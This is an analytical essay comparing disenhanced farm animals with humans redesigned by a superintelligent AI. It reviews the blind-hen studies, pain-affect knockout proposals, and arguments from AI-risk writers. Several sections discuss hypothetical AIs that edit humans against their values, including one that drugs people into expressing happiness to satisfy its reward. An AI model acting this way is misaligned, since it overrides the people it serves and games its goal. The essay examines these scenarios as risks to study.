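# Where the comparison between disenhanced livestock and humans redesigned by an AI breaks down

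## How are disenhanced farm animals compared with humans redesigned by an AI?

Animal disenhancement means removing or reducing one of an animal's capacities, such as sight or the capacity to find pain unpleasant, so that the animal fares better in given conditions. Most of the proposals concern livestock. Hens in crowded cages peck and sometimes eat each other, and people can help them either by giving them more room or by breeding hens that mind the crowding less. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have imagined something similar happening to humans. In their scenarios, an AI much more powerful than humanity cares slightly about humans, keeps them around, and changes them to fit its own idea of what is good for them.

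In both cases, a more powerful party changes the body, mind or wants of a being or its descendants. The comparison could matter for forecasting, because how humans treat animals is some evidence, perhaps the best there is, of how a stronger party treats a weaker one that it mildly cares about. It could also matter for ethics, because anyone who accepts blind hens on the ground that they suffer less needs to explain why a more docile, more contented strain of human would be worse.

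### Disenhancement and Thompson's conundrum

The word "disenhancement" comes from the philosopher Paul Thompson, who set out the problem in 2008. Schultz-Bergin's *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* describes the farming that prompted it. The United States alone raises and slaughters over 10 billion land animals a year, demand for meat grows as countries develop, and the industry regards intensive production as the way to meet that demand. Someone who expects all this to continue, and who also minds the suffering, has a reason to consider changing the animals instead of their conditions. Disenhancement leaves in place the crowding, confinement and cost limits that the industry treats as given.

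Thompson sorted the proposals into a "dumb down" approach and a "build up" approach. Dumbing down starts with a complete animal and disables something in it, through genetic engineering, tiny mechanical devices or selective breeding. The standard example is blind hens, which seem to cope better with the stresses of industrial farming. A more speculative proposal is to create "animal microcephalic lumps", organisms that would grow like normal animals but have no higher brain function and feel nothing. Building up starts with cells and genetic material and turns them into a replacement for meat, such as laboratory-grown meat. The product may be alive in some sense, but it is unlikely ever to have much of a mind. Some people find it revolting, though Schultz-Bergin observes that few think it raises the same ethical problems. That view seems right, because the process doesn't start with an animal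 that could lose anything.

The moral argument is therefore nearly all about dumbing down, and the definition at the top covers only that. But dumbing down includes quite different changes. Blinding a hen reduces its suffering indirectly, by changing how it behaves in a crowd, whereas removing the unpleasantness of pain reduces suffering directly and interferes with something that evolved for a purpose. It also matters whether the change is to a living animal or to the genes of one that does not yet exist.

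Suppose the next flock of hens in a barn is blind and suffers less than the last, with everything else about the barn unchanged. Many people still judge that somebody has done something wrong. Thompson's conundrum is that the main theories of animal ethics give this judgment very little support, and may even recommend the blind flock.

Schultz-Bergin offers an explanation for this. A consequentialist like Peter Singer judges an action by its results and takes the world as it stands, including meat-eating, so the same barn with less suffering in it is a better result. A rights theorist like Tom Regan judges whether a particular act commits a wrong, not whether it brings the world closer to one without factory farms, and so has trouble objecting to an act whose worst feature may be the farm around it. Schultz-Bergin suspects that the theories rest on a comparison between the blind flock and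 today's flock, while the intuition rests on a comparison between the blind flock and a world in which nobody keeps hens like that. If so, the theories and the intuition don't contradict each other.

This diagnosis is plausible, but it may not resolve the conundrum for everyone. Some people would presumably still recoil from the blind flock even if they believed that the barn would never change.

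### A superintelligence that cares a little

The human half of the comparison requires a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every task, including planning and engineering. The best-known recent case for worrying about one is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about the subject for two decades. In his *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their definition, which is based on the abilities to predict the world and to steer it towards a chosen outcome. He also relays their advice that saying an AI "wants" or "cares about" something need only mean that it reliably acts to bring that thing about. A chess program wants to win in this sense, because it reliably makes the moves that win.

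It also needs what one can call a weak welfare term: a small part of the AI's goals that favours human wellbeing, as the AI defines it. The AI's definition matters because it may leave out things people value. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares and Yudkowsky distinguish an AI that gives every human value a tiny weight from one that has some values resembling human ones, but incomplete or distorted. The first might use nearly everything for its own purposes and spend the remainder on giving people the lives they would choose. The second would have no complete set of human values to guide how it spent the remainder. They give the example of an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so finds the best possible day and repeats it for ever. They don't expect that particular outcome, and offer it only to show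 how much damage one missing value can do.

Soares and Yudkowsky grant, for the sake of argument, an AI that has picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to it, which is an enormous amount by any human standard. They worry less about how much the AI cares than about how this preference would interact with its other preferences, and they explain this by turning to how people feel about nature.

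Soares and Yudkowsky say that humans who want to preserve nature do not want to preserve it exactly as it is. Given the means, even the more conservation-minded might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony. Some larvae chew through the flesh of living animals, and people with enough technology would probably insist that the larvae at least anaesthetise the animals first, if they let the larvae exist at all. People do want to preserve nature, but they also want animals not to suffer horribly, and this changes what they would preserve. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the same of an AI that preferred to preserve humans. It would probably want to make some edits, and they doubt that the results would be pretty. Elsewhere in the same piece, they picture an AI that keeps a version of humanity edited to be "more palatable to it".

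Soares makes the point more bluntly in the comments under his post *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who decided to preserve the environment might well make deep changes to it, to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes. If an AI changed humans in the same way, he writes, the result would be a facsimile of humanity, which he does not count as survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this is very likely to happen. In the *Resources for Chapter 5* of the book, they hold that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even a small amount. Yet in the comments under his post, Soares calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something "kinda like humans". These statements look inconsistent, but I think they are compatible if read literally, because an AI could care about something rather like humans without caring about the humans who exist.

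The supplement also lists ways in which a little care could go wrong. Soares and Yudkowsky label these as examples, not predictions, and expect the real outcome to be stranger if events go this way at all. In one example, the AI lets humanity grow and change but slowly redesigns people by steering those changes towards what it prefers. In another, the AI grants any wish that anybody makes, with no safeguards, until someone wishes for the end of humanity, which is a disaster but not a redesign. In a third, the AI counts nearly all life forms as people and builds a paradise for nematodes. A weak welfare term therefore does not lead to redesign by itself, and something else has to push the AI to change people rather than leave them as they are.

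### Pets, cows and parasites

Writing about AI risk does mention farm animals, but hardly ever as animals altered to make them more comfortable. In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them around. Cows, he says, survive partly because humans cannot yet rearrange the matter in a cow into something more useful, and he expects that their numbers might also fall sharply if laboratory meat succeeds. Dineen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, a student's summary of the book, reports a similar remark about chickens, which people still breed, in poor conditions, because no technology has replaced them. Comparing humans to pets is no more hopeful, since, as Mowshowitz sums up the book's view, an AI could design something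 that met any want of its own better than humans did. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, repeats the book's example of orangutans, whose forests people clear without bearing them any ill will.

These stories describe replacement and neglect. Soares's cow is an example of Thompson's build-up approach, in which people assemble the product from cells and no longer need the animal. The equivalent for humans would be an AI that builds something it prefers and no longer needs people. That would be much worse than redesign, and it is a separate issue.

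One exception is *Are we the Wolves now?*, a minor forum post about an AI that breeds humans selectively. The post mainly compares these humans with dogs, but it also mentions livestock bred for meat, and its AI selects for calm, among other traits. The people it breeds would feel less stress and fear, and would be easier to manage and more content. The post then asks whether this would even be bad, since such people might feel only a fraction of the suffering that people feel now. It finds the complaint about lost autonomy emotionally appealing but hard to make logically. This is very nearly Thompson's conundrum, though the post starts from humans rather than livestock and doesn't refer to the literature on disenhancement.

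The livestock comparison joins two literatures that have mostly ignored each other, and they fit together imperfectly because the edits they discuss differ in whom they are meant to benefit. People who get rid of a deadly mosquito do it for the children, and people who make a larva use anaesthetic do it for the animal the larva is eating. A disenhanced hen is itself the intended beneficiary, even if its owner also gains. An AI could redesign humans to protect something else it values or to improve human lives by its own measure. Only the second closely resembles the hen's case or has much to do with a weak welfare term.

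### The comparison as an argument

No single source sets the livestock version out in full, but its parts fit together like this:

1. A stronger party cares a little about how a weaker party fares.
2. The stronger party measures this by its own standard, and not by the weaker party's.
3. By that standard, altering the weaker party brings a given improvement more cheaply than altering the world around it.
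4. A party that cares only a little takes the cheaper way.
5. So the stronger party alters the weaker one.
6. Whatever makes this acceptable, or wrong, when the weaker party is a farm animal makes it so when the weaker party is human.

An example with invented numbers shows how the middle steps work on a farm. Suppose an egg producer will spend up to 50 cents a hen on welfare. More space costs three dollars a hen, and a strain of hen that stays calm in a crowd costs ten cents. If the producer measures welfare by the amount of pecking and distress, and both options reduce it equally, the producer will choose the calm strain, which is also the only option within the budget. A producer who valued room to move for its own sake would not consider the two options equal. Step 2 therefore has to come before step 3, because the producer must decide what counts as an improvement before working out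 which improvement is cheaper.

For an AI, the closest thing to step 3 in this literature is an example that Hiscott takes from the book. Developers train an AI in ways that reward it when humans express approval. Once it has more power over its surroundings, it finds that the best way to achieve its goal is to drug people so that they express happiness. It changes the person because the person is the easiest thing to change. This matches the hen's case only partly, because the AI's goal is the expression of happiness and it need not care about welfare at all. The passage about mosquitoes and larvae is not an example of step 3 either, since people would edit the larvae because they dislike what larvae do, not to save resources. The idea that a slightly caring AI would alter people because doing so takes fewer resources therefore comes mainly from the farm, and it needs its own defence.

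Step 2 is also disputed. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues against Soares that a party with even a trace of kindness would notice when the recipients hated its help and would try something else.

A difference between the two cases counts against the comparison only if it makes one of the numbered steps false, or much less likely, for the AI and the humans but not for the farmer and the hens. Most differences between hens and humans, or between farmers and AIs, don't do this. For example, humans are cleverer than hens, but that alone doesn't undermine the comparison, because the argument depends on the gap between the two parties, and a superintelligence could be as far above humans as humans are above hens. Human cleverness would matter only if it brought something else with it, such as the ability to refuse.

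### Whether it would be wrong and whether it would happen

Steps 1 to 5 concern the predictive question of whether an AI with given goals would carry out a redesign, while step 6 concerns the moral question of whether the redesign would be wrong, and why. A difference between the livestock and human cases can settle one question without affecting the other, but the two are easy to confuse, particularly when the outcome is horrible.

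If a superintelligence could give everyone a splendid planet using fewer resources than it would need to rewire their brains, step 3 fails, and so does the prediction. This would not affect the judgment that the rewiring would be monstrous. If redesigning people without their agreement is a grave wrong, far worse than anything a breeder does to hens, step 6 fails, but an AI whose goals give no weight to agreement will still behave the same way.

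The comparison can also support opposite moral conclusions. Someone who approves of disenhanced hens may use step 6 to conclude that contented, redesigned humans would be no worse, while someone appalled by the redesigned humans may use it to conclude that disenhancing the hens was a mistake. The comparison doesn't show which of them is right, but it makes it harder to approve of the hens while objecting to the humans.

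There is also no agreed standard for judging a redesigned person's life. If an AI changes what people want and then satisfies the new wants, they may be doing very well by their new standards but terribly by their old ones. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), philosophers still debate what welfare is for a self that changes, and which changes of preference are legitimate. The case of a disenhanced hen seems simpler, mostly because nobody thinks a hen has views about what kind of animal it should be.

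Four differences could plausibly break a step. First, a farmer works within fixed production conditions, while a superintelligence could presumably rebuild people's surroundings as easily as the people themselves, which threatens step 3. Second, a livestock company pursues meat and money, while an AI with a weak welfare term pursues some version of human wellbeing for its own sake. This difference in motive bears on steps 1 and 2, and possibly on step 6 for those who think the reason for an act affects whether it is wrong.

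Consent and agency bear mainly on step 6. Humans can agree to a change, refuse it, or organise against it, and a hen can do none of these in the sense that matters to most moral theories. This difference affects the prediction only if the AI gives weight to a refusal or if human resistance makes redesign harder. Humans can also say what they value, whereas people have to infer a hen's preferences from its behaviour. Humans have written about their values at length, including their disagreements, so an AI would have a standard available besides its own. Step 2 depends on whether the AI would use it.

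## Does disenhancement make farm animals better off?

The comparison is based on the assumption that a disenhanced hen fares better than an ordinary one in the same barn. Philosophers have mostly granted this for the sake of argument, but it is a factual claim, and a few researchers have tested it.

### The blind hens

The University of British Columbia kept a line of Rhode Island Red chickens with a natural mutation, called rc, that leaves them blind from hatching. *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983), a thesis on these birds, compared blind and sighted hens for two months, at two densities and in two flock sizes. The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs and used 44.1 grams less feed per bird per day. They also kept more of their feathers, and crowding affected their performance less. Ali thought they were probably under less stress, but called the evidence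 circumstantial.

Ali and Cheng published the results for hens between 20 and 28 weeks old in 1985, and theirs is the study that philosophers cite. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) summarises the findings: the blind hens had less damage to their feathers and combs, but physiological measures showed no difference in stress. The blind birds also bred badly, because blind cocks had trouble making contact with the hens.

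Much of this evidence shows a benefit to the farmer more clearly than a benefit to the hen. The saving in feed is remarkable for a bird that eats little more than 100 grams a day, but Ali measured how much feed left the trough, and sighted hens may have scattered more of it. Extra eggs are also weak evidence of a good life. Researchers at the University of Guelph have a blind strain that also lays more, and according to the trade site WATTAgNet, they attribute this to how blind chickens respond to light. A hen could presumably respond that way whether or not she was enjoying herself. The condition of the feathers is the best evidence here that blind hens are better off, because being pecked is painful.

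In two later experiments with other blind lines, the blind birds did much worse. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) followed 20 blind and 20 sighted chicks for their first six weeks. From two weeks on, the blind chicks weighed less. They gathered in groups less and were less likely to do the same thing at the same time, which probably matters to a bird that normally feeds and roosts in company. They also pecked at the air, walked in circles and did what the researchers call star gazing. However, the blind chicks seemed less stressed than the sighted chicks when alone.

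In a follow-up, *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* (2015), Hocking, Haldane and colleagues added a line of chickens that hatch with sight and lose it as they grow. Both blind lines had difficulty finding or eating food in their first week. Sandøe and Hocking, who worked on both experiments, give some of the figures in their 2014 paper. Sighted adults spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6% for birds that went blind later and 8.2% for birds blind from hatching. Nearly 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died early, compared with 4% of the sighted chicks. Collins and colleagues had also seen more deaths among blind chicks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

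Sandøe and colleagues suggest that the first experiment's result was so different because its sighted hens were faring badly. These hens did a lot of feather-pecking, pulling and cannibalism, and were probably very stressed. Such an experiment compares two groups, so the blind hens can look better off simply because the sighted ones are miserable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blind hen's life scores 50 out of 100 in any flock, while a sighted hen's scores 40 in a violent flock and 70 in a calm one. Blindness then looks like a gain of 10 points in the violent flock and a loss of 20 in the calm one, although the blind hen's life is the same in both.

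The result may also look too favorable because the study began with 20-week-old hens, so it left out any chicks that died in their first two weeks.

A violent flock may still be the right control, because people proposed blind hens for barns in which sighted hens do badly. The later experiments have the opposite weakness. Collins and colleagues kept 40 chicks in eight pens, or about five to a pen, far fewer than in a commercial barn. Hocking and colleagues compared their blind lines with White Leghorns, so some of the differences might come from breed rather than blindness. Nobody seems to have followed blind and sighted hens of the same stock from hatching to slaughter in a flock of commercial size. Sandøe and colleagues consider it implausible that the blind hens would be better off. They are probably right about the lines they studied, because only a very large reduction in pecking could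 make up for losing nearly a third of the chicks.

The rc line might do better than those lines, though the latest evidence is hard to interpret. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026) is a preprint from August 2026 on an experiment that received its ethical approval in 2002. The experimenter held each bird on its back for 15 seconds, let go, and timed how long it stayed there, since a frightened chicken plays dead for longer. In this experiment, the blind and sighted birds came from the same matings and weighed about the same. The blind birds were harder to put into this state and generally got up sooner. By ten weeks, though, this difference in how soon they got up remained only in the males, which aren't the birds kept for eggs.

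The test itself may also be misleading. The rc mutation disrupts a signalling molecule used in both the eye and the brain, and the preprint suggests that this may interfere directly with the freezing response, so a blind bird might get up even though it is frightened. Arshami and Cheng (2007) also cite reports of differences in the heart, kidneys, liver, thymus, thyroid and gonads of birds with the mutation.

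Even simple behaviour is hard to interpret. The preprint describes walking in circles as how blind chicks explore and find food, but Collins and colleagues classed it as abnormal.

Blind hens don't fit easily into an unchanged barn, which somewhat weakens a proposal whose main attraction is that the farm stays as it is. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007) reports that a strain that goes blind in its first three weeks was less aggressive and less stressed by people. But the researchers had to replace the nipple drinkers with cups that the birds could find, and the blind birds adapted better when they had sighted birds to follow.

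### Removing the unpleasantness of pain

In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), the philosopher Adam Shriver proposed a more direct method than blindness. He argued that if too few people will give up meat to end factory farming, farmers should switch to animals engineered to detect pain but not mind it.

The idea depends on a distinction between the sensory and affective dimensions of pain. The sensory dimension covers where a pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or throbs, and is associated with activity in the somatosensory cortex. The affective dimension is how unpleasant the pain is, and is associated mostly with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. People with damage to the anterior cingulate report that they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant, and people on morphine report something similar. Shriver also cites the reverse case, a patient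 with damage to the somatosensory cortex who felt a vague unpleasantness but could not locate or describe it.

Animals can't report how pain feels, so researchers watch what they avoid. If an experimenter repeatedly hurts a rat's sensitive paw in a dark chamber, the rat comes to prefer a light one. A rat with a damaged anterior cingulate still pulls its paw away each time, but it doesn't come to prefer the light chamber. It seems to detect the pain without minding it enough to go elsewhere.

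Shriver then turns to two experiments on "knockout" mice, which have particular genes disabled. Wei and colleagues removed two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, that help strengthen connections between neurons in the anterior cingulate after an injury. These mice reacted normally to a hot plate and other brief pains, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the paw much less over the next few hours. Because the enzymes are also active elsewhere in the brain, the researchers injected the anterior cingulate with a chemical that makes up for their absence, and the licking returned. This is good evidence that the effect happens in the anterior cingulate, but weaker evidence that the mice found the pain less unpleasant, because some scientists doubt that licking measures unpleasantness.

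The second experiment used a better measure, whether mice learned to avoid the place where they had received formalin. Chen and colleagues looked for a gene that is highly active in the anterior cingulate but not in other parts of the brain, and chose the gene for a peptide called P311. Mice without the gene had normal sensitivity to heat and pressure, but did not learn to avoid the place.

None of this had been tried on a farm animal. Shriver's evidence that P311 has the same function in other mammals was a personal communication from Chen, and Shriver acknowledges that knockouts do not always have the same effect in more complex species. The AC1 and AC8 knockout seemed to reduce only lasting pain. All the evidence came from mammals, while most farmed land animals are chickens. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* points out that getting from mice to cows would probably involve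 many failed animals, whose suffering belongs in the calculation.

A successful knockout could still leave an animal worse off. One of Shriver's own examples is the joint damage that sows and veal calves develop when they can barely move. Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good*, reply that pain makes an animal keep its weight off a bad joint, which helps the joint heal. Latimer, in *Why We Should Genetically 'Disenhance' Animals Used in Factory Farms*, a prize-winning student essay, argues that pain has no protective use for an animal confined in a pen with few ways to hurt itself. This may be true of a sow in a crate, but Monsó and Hintze point out that most farmed animals live in large groups, where they fight and can learn a lot from being hurt.

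Disenhancement may also affect mothering, since mammals with a damaged anterior cingulate stop responding to the cries of their young. Shriver treats this as a possible benefit, because dairy cows show distress when farmers take their calves away. Kazez (2009) is more wary, noting that breeders who select for one trait keep getting others, such as extra nervousness in white Dalmatians. Even if indifferent mothers suit dairy farms, they could harm piglets, which depend on their mothers' attention.

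The largest uncertainty is whether disenhanced animals would lose pleasure as well as pain. Shriver and McConnachie (2018), in *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare*, see no reason to expect this, since people born unable to feel pain enjoy themselves normally. Monsó and Hintze consider a more drastic case, an imaginary pig called Wilbur who cannot feel pain, fear, frustration, boredom or anything else bad. They speculate that he could never become absorbed in a difficult task, because a task is only a challenge if it can frustrate or worry you. They admit that theorists disagree about whether good feelings depend on bad ones. Evidence from people who feel no pain doesn't resolve this disagreement, because most of them presumably still get bored. Monsó and Hintze nevertheless agree with Shriver that disenhanced animals would be better off than farm animals are now, but object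 that they would be worse off than they could be.

### What breeders have produced by 2026

Seventeen years after Shriver's paper, nobody seems to have bred a pig, cow or hen that feels pain without minding it. Shriver and McConnachie wrote in 2018 that commercial farming used no animals engineered for better welfare and described the removal of pain as speculative. The blind hens come from natural mutations, and as of 2014 no commercial breeder had adopted them.

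The most ambitious recent attempt came from the Far Out Initiative, a small company founded in 2023. It was inspired by Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who appears to have lived with almost no pain, anxiety or grief. Researchers at University College London linked her condition to two genetic differences, one in the gene FAAH and one in a neighbouring stretch of DNA called FAAH-OUT. The company hoped to edit the same differences into livestock. By the time of Scott Alexander's *Profile* (2024), it had made animals its first priority because editing human embryos was illegal. Alexander also reported a serious reason to doubt the plan. A search of the UK Biobank, a large database of volunteers' health and genes, had found several other people with Cameron's pattern of mutations, and none were unusually resistant to pain.

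The Far Out Initiative's *An Update* (May 2026) announces the end of the programme for both humans and livestock. It cites the Biobank result and a Pfizer drug that raised the relevant brain chemical tenfold without relieving arthritis pain. It also argues that Cameron's mutations affected her brain development from the embryo onwards, so changing an adult's brain chemistry could not reproduce her condition. That argument hardly applies to the livestock plan, since a breeder would edit the embryo. But if the mutations don't explain Cameron's condition, editing them into a calf won't help either. The company now plans to use ultrasound on the brain circuits that it associates with chronic suffering.

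Existing gene-edited farm animals are mostly edited to resist disease. Teagasc, Ireland's agriculture authority, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a pig resistant to PRRS, a serious viral disease. WSU Extension, part of Washington State University, describes a calf named Ginger that showed no symptoms when exposed to bovine viral diarrhoea. Researchers have also produced hornless cattle, which spares the animals a painful dehorning. These cattle are at most a mild case of disenhancement, because they lack a body part rather than a mental capacity.

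Friends of the Earth (2026), an environmental campaign group, objects even to these animals. It complains that such projects redesign animals to endure factory farms, and warns of unexpected mutations and physical abnormalities.

### The welfare-only view after the hens

On the welfare-only view, nothing matters morally except how well lives go for those who live them. Sandøe and colleagues mostly equate how well a life goes with how it feels. The animal welfare scientist John Webster had used Thompson's conundrum to argue against this view, saying that a theory that can be used to defend breeding blind hens must be leaving something out.

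Sandøe and colleagues give the quickest reply, that blind hens probably don't feel better. But they recognise that an opponent could say this reply only holds by luck, since some other disenhancement might make animals feel better.

They also point out that an option can be better than the present one and still be the wrong choice. Many people think this about enriched cages, which give hens perches, a nest and somewhere to dust-bathe, but might delay good free-range systems. Someone who cares only about welfare can object to blind hens for the same reason, but the objection needs evidence that a better option is likely to emerge and that blind hens would be likely to hinder it.

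Sandøe and colleagues explain the revulsion at blind hens using the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between everyday moral reactions and critical thinking. The everyday reaction makes sense, because quick technical fixes for complicated biological problems usually fail and a blind chicken will probably have a harder life. But they conclude that, on reflection, the burden of proof is on anyone who still objects when the fix works and nothing better is available. They doubt that appeals to an animal's nature or its rights will meet that burden.

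This defence is consistent, but the later experiments make its implications seem easier to accept than they are. If geneticists did breed a contented blind flock, and no better system were likely, a defender of the view would have to welcome it. The experiments make that situation less likely, but it is no easier to accept for people who find it repellent.

Whether disenhancement makes an animal better off also depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, removing one of an animal's wants may be a loss, because satisfying that want would have pleased it. But if welfare is the satisfaction of whatever wants the animal has, removing one does no harm. Sandøe and colleagues suspect that this makes the second account more permissive about disenhancement, and perhaps less plausible. An AI that measured human welfare by the proportion of wants satisfied could raise the score by removing wants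 that are hard to satisfy.

### Revulsion and the "human proxy"

To "wirehead" an animal is to make it feel good, or stop it feeling bad, by acting directly on its brain. *Wirehead your Chickens* (2018), a forum post addressed to people who want to do as much good as possible, suggests breeding chickens with smaller brains, numbing them with drugs, removing whatever part of the brain produces suffering, or amputating body parts at birth that would cause discomfort later. The post argues that people reject such ideas because they imagine what they would find acceptable in the chicken's place. It calls this imagined judgment a human proxy for animal suffering, and claims that most people care about the proxy rather than the suffering.

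Many commenters object that this misdescribes what people value. Someone who opposes the amputations may, without being confused, care about the chicken's pleasure, health or autonomy as well as its pain. One commenter asks why anybody who rejects the idea that only pleasure and pain matter for humans should accept it for chickens. Another defends *Wirehead your Chickens*, observing that campaigners usually give suffering as their reason for helping farm animals, and that anyone who means this literally should take wireheading seriously. The author later retreats to roughly the same position, asking only that people be honest about what they value.

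*Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009), a philosopher's blog post responding to proposals like Shriver's, answers the question about humans and chickens by arguing that physical damage is bad for humans even when it doesn't hurt, because it interferes with their goals and projects. Animals without such projects have only their feelings at stake. If that is right, step 6 of the comparison is doubtful, because a painless but damaged life would be bad for a human but not for a hen.

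The blind hens suggest another way to understand the revulsion, which most of the exchange overlooks. People who imagined being a blind chicken and didn't like it were using a crude human stand-in, but they were probably right about the chicken, and closer to the truth than people who went by eggs and feed. One short comment under the post comes close to this point, saying that nobody has a good measure of suffering for arbitrary mammals, and that a breeder who wanted chickens to enjoy pain would need a measure that stayed reliable when used as a target. By Goodhart's law, measures tend to become unreliable once people aim at them. For example, if a breeder selects for birds that get up quickly after being held on their backs, some of the selected birds may be terrified but unable to freeze.

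### Would a more capable designer get it right?

A farmer who switched to blind hens because of the 1985 study, hoping for happier birds, would probably have ended up with hungry chicks that bumped into things. The switch would have failed by the farmer's own standard, and recognizing that doesn't require a theory of animal nature or dignity.

A superintelligence should avoid most mistakes of this sort. The blind-hen studies produced misleading or unclear results because they were short, used unsuitable controls, or relied on a mutation that had unintended effects. Shriver's proposal has gaps because nobody knows what the knockouts would do in a cow. An AI that understood the biology well enough to redesign a human safely would presumably foresee the side effects.

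A superintelligence may not know how a mind it has redesigned feels. Much of the evidence about the anterior cingulate comes from patients who could tell their doctors that they still felt pain but didn't mind it. For a mind unlike any before it, there are no earlier reports to draw on, and the redesign may have changed the behaviour that an observer would check. Perhaps a superintelligence could work out feelings from the details of a brain, but nobody today knows how to do that, or whether it is possible.

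Making an AI more capable would not correct a bad definition of welfare. The researchers who bred and tested blind hens used weight, pecking and flocking as evidence of how the birds were doing, so thin chicks could count against blindness. A superintelligence would also let contrary evidence change its opinion if it cared about how people's lives felt to them and used calmness as a sign of that. If its goal were calmness itself, it could make people perfectly calm and succeed completely by its own standard. Learning more about human brains would only help it do this more efficiently.

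The hens' problems do little to make redesign less likely, because a redesigner that is wrong about welfare will go ahead as readily as one that is right, unless it has doubts. A cautious farmer who had read Collins and colleagues would try a few blind hens before replacing the flock. A superintelligence that understood biology very well would have less reason to start small, even if it was wrong about what makes a life good.

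## Does the comparison fail because an AI need not take living conditions as fixed?

The case for disenhancing livestock assumes that intensive farming will continue. Shriver bases his argument for livestock that don't mind pain on the principle that people should reduce unnecessary suffering. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* explains that he takes this principle from Peter Singer. If people were willing to give up meat, the same principle would imply that they should close the farms.

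A superintelligence that could rebuild cities and climates could hardly claim that it had no other way to help. This greatly weakens the moral half of the comparison. It weakens the prediction less, because an AI that is able to improve the world may still find that changing the people in it takes fewer resources.

### Who has to take the barn as given

Whether production conditions are fixed depends on who is choosing. The philosopher Adam Henschke argued in 2012 that reducing suffering doesn't count in favour of disenhancement, because there are better ways to reduce suffering, such as ending industrial farming or paying for clean water. Schultz-Bergin replies that the people who would carry out disenhancement don't have these options. A welfare scientist at a meat company can propose only changes that leave the company solvent. If she took the job because it was her best chance to help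 animals, she might reasonably pick disenhancement from the few options she has.

Companies usually have more than one affordable option, though. Schultz-Bergin notes that the same company might pay for sensory enrichment, which gives the animals more to see and do. He also mentions Temple Grandin, a scientist who has worked with the meat industry on reforms. Grandin is known for curved chutes with solid walls, which keep cattle calmer on the way to slaughter because they can't see what is ahead. The chutes change the building without altering the cattle. So even under tight cost limits, someone who defends disenhancement needs to show that no affordable changes to the barn remain.

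### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Schultz-Bergin explains this with a distinction from political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory is about the best way to arrange an institution, or the whole world, if one could do so by fiat. It ignores human biases, existing injustices and the burdens of making the change. Non-ideal theory takes at least some of these into account. It can treat them as limits on what a person can do, or use them to plan a route to something better. Such a route might include a small step backward that makes a larger step forward possible.

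In these terms, Singer's and Regan's theories are non-ideal, while the intuition against blind hens belongs to ideal theory. Thompson's later work stays on the non-ideal side. He thinks intensive production and the diseases it causes will continue for the foreseeable future, and that disenhancement could spare animals a great deal of suffering in the meantime. Ideal theorists tend to answer that intensive farming is wrong in principle, so marginal improvements don't address the problem.

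Both ideal and non-ideal theory seem necessary, because an ideal with no way to reach it doesn't help this year's hens, and a policy made without an ideal might make a better system harder to reach. But the non-ideal case for disenhancement depends on its forecast that living conditions will last. According to UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare Strategy* (2026), the British government planned to open a consultation on cages for laying hens in January 2026. A consultation is far short of a ban, and world demand for meat is still growing. Still, a government that could ban cages has much less reason than an egg company to treat them as fixed.

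### The entrenchment objection

Henschke also argues that if industrial farming is unjustified, and disenhancement maintains it, then disenhancement is unjustified too. Stated that simply, the argument implies that vets also do wrong when they treat sick hens, since this helps the farm keep going, but few people think they do.

A more modest version resembles the worry that enriched cages delay free-range farming. Much of the pressure for reform comes from people upset by how the animals live. If the animals suffer less, or customers believe they do, that pressure may fall, and better options such as cultured meat may arrive later or not at all. Conditions could also get worse. Suppose hens become badly distressed at 10 birds per square metre, and a new strain reaches the same level of distress only at 15. If a producer responds by keeping 15 birds per square metre, each bird is as distressed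 as before, and the same space now holds 50% more birds in distress.

The objection is much stronger against a slight improvement than against a thorough one, at least for someone who counts only suffering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cultured meat would replace the farms in 30 years, and that disenhancement would halve the animals' suffering but delay the replacement. The animals would suffer more in total only if the delay exceeded 30 years, because 60 years at half the suffering equals 30 years at the full amount. If disenhancement removed only a tenth of the suffering, a delay of about three and a half years would be enough.

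There is some evidence that better options are coming. FarmingUK's *UK expands lab-grown food scheme to include precision fermentation* (2026) reports that a British programme for regulating lab-grown food will now also cover ingredients made by microbes. This suggests that regulators expect products to assess, but it gives little indication of whether those products will be cheap. There is no direct evidence that disenhanced animals would delay these products, since nobody sells such animals.

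Poor living conditions could become more entrenched in the human case. Breeding calmer hens doesn't change the minds of the people who object to battery cages. If an AI removed a desire from everyone, however, the people most likely to ask for what they had lost would no longer want it.

### Rules on gene-edited livestock

Some advisers on gene editing have explicitly rejected fitting animals to bad conditions. The fullest British treatment is *Genome editing and farmed animal breeding* (2021) by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine. The council concluded that present food and farming systems are morally indefensible, so it did not want to take them as given. Its example of a misuse of gene editing is a change that lets animals endure overcrowding with less damage to their health.

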